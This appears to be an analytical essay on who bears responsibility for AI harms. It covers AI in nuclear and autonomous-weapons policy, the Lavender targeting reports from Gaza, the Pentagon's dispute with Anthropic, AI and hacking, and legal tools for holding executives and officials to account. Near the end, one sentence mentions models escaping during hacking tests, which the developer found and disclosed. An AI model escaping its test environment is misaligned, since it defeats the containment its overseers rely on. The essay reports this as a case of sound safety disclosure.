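On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary published by the American Presidency Project. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never before said this jointly (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He added that neither country had seemed about to hand control to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over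 nuclear weapons*, 2024).

So the statement probably changed little at the time. It also doesn't address the tracking problem, in which a human decides to fire because AI has made one side's weapons look vulnerable. Biden's own policy was a little broader, keeping a human "in the loop" for informing decisions about nuclear use as well as carrying them out, according to Liang (2024) in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. This would give some protection against a president acting on a false warning that no person had checked.

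President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026. The unclassified text of the memorandum that replaced it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, but this omission is weak evidence that nuclear policy changed.

Some members of Congress want to put the rule into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Her ban would have addressed the structural danger more directly, because planning a first strike includes locating the enemy's missiles.

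### Bob Work's condition and Hegseth's race

Bob Work predicted that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage, but American policy never included that condition. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first policy in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Carter's Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It set rules for developing such weapons and did not ban them.

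According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must both approve a weapon covered by the 2023 version before formal development starts, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review for "urgent military need". In principle, investigators should be able to trace each approval or waiver to a few officials.

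In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Trump justified faster adoption partly by accusing competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". That resembles the first half of Work's condition. But Trump also wrote that the United States should "continue" to have better technology than its adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with the second half.

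Pentagon planners may also have been preparing for the condition to be met. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), which summarizes a Western news report, describes a revised American targeting doctrine. According to the summary, people still initiate attacks under current rules, but the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account from Russian state media, an arm of a hostile government, but the reasoning it describes is close to Work's.

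In January 2026 Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want it to begin operating by October 2027. A new command like this needs authorisation from Congress, but West and Strasiser wrote that without new legislation Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Many of the command's drones may still need a person to approve each attack, so its creation doesn't show that anyone has approved a fully autonomous weapon.

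On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter about the risks of a "rapid update" to the directive. Gallego wrote that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, DefenseScoop reported.

In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. NPR reported that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said that their project's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses these gaps. The office responsible for teaching the principles had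 filled only three of its ten authorized posts. Foreign competition does not easily explain why such a large department left the other seven empty.

Congress is partly responsible for the hurry. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a robotics command of its own, according to the Arms Control Association. Its draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

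### Who approved Lavender's targets

The best-documented example of AI choosing targets in wartime comes from Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found them about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

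The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to verify every target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and no court has tested their account.

The New York Times (2024) reported that on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, the military's high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. The army said that its rules had changed but remained lawful. If this report and Abraham's are both right, senior commanders set the permitted risk to civilians, someone whom Abraham's sources did not name approved the lists, and junior officers confirmed individual names.

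If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of them. Fifty analysts could have spent ten minutes checking each name and finished in about fifteen eight-hour days. We can't tell how many lives this would have saved, because a proper check might take much longer and analysts under pressure might still have trusted the machine. But spending only 20 seconds on each name seems to have been a choice about how many strikes to carry out and how quickly.

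Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because a person approved each target. The review Carter created could therefore miss software that makes nearly all of the decision. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the later events from the court's opinion:

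- In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

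Few decisions about military AI have such a clear public record, and Anthropic's lawsuits are a large part of the reason. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the government's two legal designations of the company unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in its continued reliance on Claude. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal. The courts ruled on how the Pentagon may legally treat its suppliers, not on whether it should use AI in autonomous weapons.

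Hegseth has a fair argument that elected officials, not a software company, should decide how the military fights. But officials who claim that authority are also responsible for the result. He could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier without designating Anthropic a risk, although the court evidently found his concern about existing systems reasonable.

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to prevent autonomous weapons, because other companies can supply AI. Trump's June memorandum makes each supplier easier to replace. It orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies, ensure that no company can switch off an AI system the military depends on, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly defy the policy. In terms of the earlier formula, Trump deliberately raised *r*, the chance that someone else will step in when one company holds back. If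 Anthropic ever gives in, Amodei can cite this pressure as an excuse, but Trump can't, because he created it.

### Does AI favour hackers?

Many cyberattacks have identifiable perpetrators. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six named Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya, malicious software that damaged companies around the world in 2017. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. China denied involvement. If the accusations are correct, both cases are clearly misuse, because people decided to attack and used software to do it.

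The structural claim is that governments may hack each other even when neither wants to attack. Breaking into a well-defended network takes time, and a government that waits for a crisis may be too late. A government therefore breaks in early, perhaps only to learn what its rival is planning. The rival finds the intruder, can't tell spying from preparation for sabotage, and breaks into the first government's networks in return. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that AI would make it worse by helping attackers more than defenders.

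AI could help either attackers or defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has tools that find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws on average. If defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers can use 100*p*(1 − *p*/2).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
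|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better AI helps attackers first and defenders later, while in the last column it never helps defenders. Software makers, hospitals, banks and ministries decide how fast to fix security flaws, so they partly decide whether AI favours attackers. Many have little money and few skilled staff for the work.

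Long before AI could do much of the hacking, governments were also breaking into networks early. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, which China denied. In 2018, the Pentagon adopted a policy of "defending forward", or disrupting threats at their source, and Trump made it easier for the military to approve cyber operations abroad. These decisions are good evidence that the dilemma exists, but nobody has measured how much AI adds to it.

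AI developers influence the balance between attackers and defenders when they decide who gets a model first. Stratfor reported that in June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. Axios reported that in August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. A small number of executives and officials can therefore give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools.

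### What secrecy hides

Lawsuits exposed internal messages at Facebook and Google, but outsiders rarely see equivalent military records. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss reviews of specific autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon had earlier indicated that no weapon had needed the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or officials had waived it. The public could not tell which explanation was right, although the two have very different implications for blame.

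Congress can now find out more than the public can. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises a measure requiring the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted. The committees could then ask whether the need was urgent. Voters would still depend on the committees to share what they learned.

Secrecy differs from the problem of many hands. A weapons review may produce an approval signed by a named official, so the government knows who decided even if nobody else does. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing how well a navy tracks submarines would help a rival hide its own. But officials who choose what to classify can also hide their mistakes.

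Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. The United States has courts, a congressional watchdog and journalists with Pentagon sources, and Israeli officers have talked to reporters. Russia and China publish far less about who approves their weapons. A list of named decision makers will therefore overrepresent Americans and Israelis.

### Applying the tests to governments

| Choice | Who made it | Knew the risk? | Workable alternative? | Would it have helped? |
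|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building systems to track rivals' nuclear forces | Heads of government and defence ministries | Probably | Uncertain, because limits are hard to verify | Possibly, but no such war has happened |
| Relying on Lavender after brief checks | Israeli commanders; no named person | Yes, if the officers' account is right | Yes, longer checks | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Speeding up American autonomous weapons | Trump and Hegseth, with support in Congress | Yes, in general terms | Yes, fuller oversight and slower revision | Too early to tell |
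| Entering rivals' networks before a crisis | Several governments | Probably | Uncertain | Little, if only one government stopped |
| Releasing models that are good at hacking | Company executives | Yes | Yes, giving defenders access first | Probably, at least for a time |

The structural description fits hacking between states best. Dozens of governments and criminal groups can break into networks, so one country's restraint would leave most of the danger in place and might deprive it of useful warning of an attack. The description fits nuclear tracking less well, because very few countries could threaten American, Russian or Chinese submarines. If the United States stopped trying to track China's submarines, no other country could easily take over. As in July 1914, restraint by one great power could make a large difference. It could also leave that country worse off if its rival didn't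 reciprocate, so a president would have a reasonable excuse for refusing to take that risk alone, though refusing even to discuss mutual limits would be harder to defend.

Fear of falling behind can explain why a government develops autonomous weapons, but it explains much less about how carelessly the government does so. Hegseth can fill seven oversight posts despite China's progress, and Hamas's attack did not determine how long an Israeli analyst spent checking a name. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the commanders who accepted a known error rate and such short checks bear the most responsibility, because people were already dying as a result.

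## Does naming the decision makers reduce the harm?

Working out who made a harmful choice helps people only through its consequences. It may lead to compensation, deter future executives or show a legislature which rule to change. It may also end with a junior employee being punished while the people who set the targets carry on as before.

### The moral crumple zone

Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash and absorb force that would otherwise reach the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argued that the nearest human operator often plays a similar role for an automated system. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

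One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots.

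In May 2026 a French appeals court reversed an acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) is appealing and says the ruling contradicts the prosecutors' submissions. If the ruling stands, it will have moved the blame from the pilots to the companies seventeen years after the crash. No executive was on trial, and the court fined each company €225,000, the legal maximum, or about €1,000 for each person who died.

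Elish also discusses the Uber crash, which fits her idea less well. The Air France pilots faced misleading warnings, whereas Rafaela Vasquez, the only person convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death, could have braked if she had been watching the road.

Experiments suggest that people shift blame in this way even when nobody encourages them to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, three of them first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. One of the three added the AI's whole 15 per cent to the company's share. Another changed the split to 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so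 the company's share fell once the AI could not be blamed.

About 36 per cent of the participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In 73 per cent of those judgments, some of the machine's share later went to the user or the victim. Counting all of these as misplaced blame assumes that the company should take the machine's whole share, which is debatable. If the share could fairly be divided in proportion to everyone's original fault, the user or victim received too much in only 27 per cent. The participants also read short descriptions alone, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports a similar tendency to hold the human member of a human–AI team responsible. An inquiry that stops at the first plausible culprit is therefore likely to miss others who were responsible.

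### What happens after AI incidents

The companies behind most AI incidents are known, but they seldom say much in response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The developer and the deployer were both known in 71.5 per cent of them. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses to the harm. Only five of these reports were official, proactive statements by a responsible company, and none explained in any detail what the company would do differently.

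Incidents in which one organisation both built and deployed the system made up 45 per cent of the database but 33 per cent of the incidents with responses. Those with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with responses. Richards and her co-authors conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability.

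That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison behind it is weak. With only 48 incidents, the gap between 45 and 33 per cent could be chance. The responses in the anonymous cases also came from people such as victims and legislators, not from whoever did the harm. Most of these cases involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, a 14-year-old student lobbied in Washington, and state politicians promised a new law. People may have demanded legislation because they had nobody to sue.

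*What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository, and recorded what anyone did afterwards.

| Action | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Penalty, such as a fine, ban or dismissal | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
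| Change to a law or an organisation's policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |

*Who Was Responsible?* classifies 22 per cent of the incidents as having led to actions that could be interpreted as aimed at structural factors, although elsewhere it puts the share involving some kind of reform at 28 per cent. Even the lower figure is generous, because it includes product recalls and redesigns, most of which affected a single company and left its rivals' incentives unchanged. Governments changed a law or policy in only about 5 per cent of the incidents.

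A language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of the actions, so the smallest percentages could be quite inaccurate. Both collections also miss harms that never reached the news and settlements that companies kept private. Neither study measured whether any response prevented later harm. Still, companies were rarely punished and rarely changed much, so these incidents are a poor test of either remedy.

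### Directors and the duty of oversight

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee serious risks. If they neglect it, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. Lawyers call these suits *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 case. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) distinguishes three kinds: claims that directors had no system for learning about a major risk, that they ignored a clear warning, and that they approved a plan to make money by breaking the law.

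In all three, shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Directors rarely write down that they are ignoring a danger, so judges have to infer what they were thinking from their actions. For decades judges routinely dismissed such claims. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a deadly listeria outbreak. According to *Three Lessons From Three Years* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022), judges refused to dismiss the claims in four of the next nine opinions.

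A claim that survives dismissal can still fail, but it gives directors a strong reason to settle. Shiman (2025) reviewed all the Delaware decisions in *Oversizing Caremark* and found that courts rarely hold directors liable. Other states can be even more lenient. According to Fiegenbaum's *Caremark’s Fractured State*, almost half of the jurisdictions outside Delaware protect directors from all liability for purely defective oversight. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) noted in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026.

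Boeing's directors have faced this kind of claim twice. Two crashes of the company's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Judge Morgan Zurn let the shareholders' suit go ahead in 2021, partly because the board had lacked a committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237 million, the largest settlement in a Delaware oversight case, according to Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*.

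In January 2024 a panel blew out of another Boeing plane in flight because four bolts were missing. Shareholders sued again. By then the board was receiving detailed safety reports, and the shareholders argued that these were warnings the directors had ignored. Zurn dismissed the claims in August 2026, agreeing with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, describes the ruling as a defence of good-faith judgment. Their law firm represents Boeing and the directors, but the ruling seems consistent with the law. The duty of oversight usefully requires directors to try to learn about danger, but it doesn't require them to succeed in preventing it.

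### Officers who did not know

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American prosecutors can sometimes convict an executive without proving that the executive knew about a violation. They need to show only that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 because rats had got into a food warehouse. Park had delegated the problem to subordinates, but he knew that the same arrangements had already failed at another warehouse.

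The penalty can be heavier. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three months in jail. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 by two to one.

The doctrine drops the knowledge test but keeps a version of the other tests, since an executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. That makes it useful against executives who arrange not to hear bad news, but harsh on an honest manager whose staff hid the problem. Prosecutors use it sparingly, mainly under food, drug and environmental laws. It might apply to the maker of an AI medical device, but no general American AI law gives prosecutors a similar tool against the head of a chatbot company or a social network.

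### Britain names the manager in advance

The British bank HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed public money. Regulators fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed the regulators' decisions in 2015, criticised them for not properly considering whether to investigate others. A parliamentary commission had found in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

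Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each British bank to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of the area where the breach happened, provided they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

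A similar statement at Uber's self-driving division would have named the person in charge of deciding how many operators each test car needed. Accident investigators could attribute that decision only to the division. The regime can't show what a manager knew, but it makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because the manager has accepted the job of finding out.

In 2018 a botched computer migration at TSB locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB had properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. An AI version of the regime might work in much the same way, holding a named executive responsible for a system that another company built. But the technology chief may end up taking the blame for a board that wanted the project finished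 quickly.

There is little evidence on whether the regime works. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms have reason to please their regulator, and the evaluation had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Regulators have fined few people under it. That could mean managers are taking more care, or that cases against them are still hard to prove.

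### Who ends up paying

An executive who loses in court may pay nothing. Companies usually pay their directors' legal bills and buy insurance that covers most settlements. Insurers paid the $237 million Boeing settlement, and they also paid in the privacy suit against Meta's directors. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

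Insurance gives injured companies someone able to pay, and without it few careful people would join a board, because one lawsuit could ruin them. Insurers can also refuse to cover reckless companies. But insurance weakens deterrence, and when the company pays, the cost falls on shareholders who may have had no say in the decision. Shareholders sometimes try to recover the money from those allegedly responsible. One sued after Regions Bank paid $191 million over its overdraft fees, and the Delaware Court of Chancery let part of the case proceed in 2025.

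British financial regulators are stricter about the fines they impose. Their rules forbid firms from paying an employee's fine and forbid insurance against such fines. Barclays therefore could not pay the £642,430 fine that Jes Staley, then its chief executive, received in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

Public officials have more protection than executives. Nobody can sue an American president for damages over official acts, or a member of Congress over a vote. People harmed by a federal employee's negligence must usually sue the government instead, and they cannot recover anything for harm from a policy choice. When officials lose, the public normally pays. Joanna Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, found that American police officers personally paid 0.02 per cent of the money people won in civil rights cases against them.

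This protection has a decent reason behind it. A minister who could lose a house over every unpopular decision might avoid making any, and voters can remove a bad minister. But civilians caught in another country's war can't vote in that country, and they have little chance of using lawsuits to hold the commander who approved a careless strike to account.

### Would changing the incentives work better?

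A company could dismiss someone after every disaster without changing the schedule that makes disasters likely. People who prefer structural reform can point to Boeing again. It replaced its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, after the 737 MAX crashes, but the pressure to deliver aircraft quickly continued, and the panel came off under his successor. Prosecutors charged only one individual over the crashes, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

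*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) adds that public attention is limited, so blaming individuals tends to draw it away from demands for new rules. It gives the example of ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes, which leaves the checking to the user. But the individuals in this argument are users, so it is a reason to look for the people responsible higher up in the company. The paper's remedies also include repercussions for AI harms.

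Muilenburg's departure is also a poor test of personal accountability, because he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Executives' incentives depend partly on what they stand to lose when things go wrong. Suppose a manager will earn a £200,000 bonus for launching a product before it is safe, but risks a £1 million fine. If the chance of being fined is 5 per cent, the expected cost is £50,000, which is less than the bonus. If an insurer covers nine tenths of the fine, the expected cost to the manager falls to £5,000. Without insurance, a 25 per cent chance of a fine raises the expected cost to £250,000, and a manager who cares only about money will wait.

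Calling the early launch "structural" leaves out the regulator who made the fine unlikely and the legislators who allowed the insurance. A rule that applies to every company makes a rival's manager less likely to launch early instead. Personal penalties can therefore change the structure, provided they apply to everyone in the same position.

Banking history offers unusually good evidence that personal liability affects how much risk bankers take. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so some bankers had less family wealth at stake than others. Banks run by those with more protection borrowed more heavily and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. These were small banks 150 years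 ago, and modern executives seldom risk their family's fortune, so the effect of a typical fine today is probably weaker.

Aviation offers evidence against naming people, because fear of punishment leads them to hide mistakes. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their own errors. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the Danish air traffic service. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but nobody can fix problems that controllers hide.

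Denmark's protection excluded gross negligence, however, and a controller who failed to report an incident could still be punished. In the early-launch example, suppose hiding test results cuts the manager's chance of a fine from 25 to 10 per cent. The expected cost falls to £100,000, and launching early becomes profitable again. A heavy separate penalty for hiding results would remove the incentive to hide them without increasing the penalty for honest mistakes.

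*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from industrial disasters. It recommends making clear beforehand who is accountable for each decision, and investigating failures to improve the system instead of looking mainly for someone to blame. It also warns that letting people raise concerns achieves little if the organisation has not agreed to act on them. In 1986, managers launched the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings about the cold.

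The two approaches work best together when investigators protect people who report their own errors and regulators penalise executives who ignore the reports. Anthropic, for instance, searched its own hacking tests for models that had escaped and disclosed what it found. A law that fined staff for every escape would have given them a reason not to look. If the law instead required a named executive to look, disclosure would be safer for the executive too.
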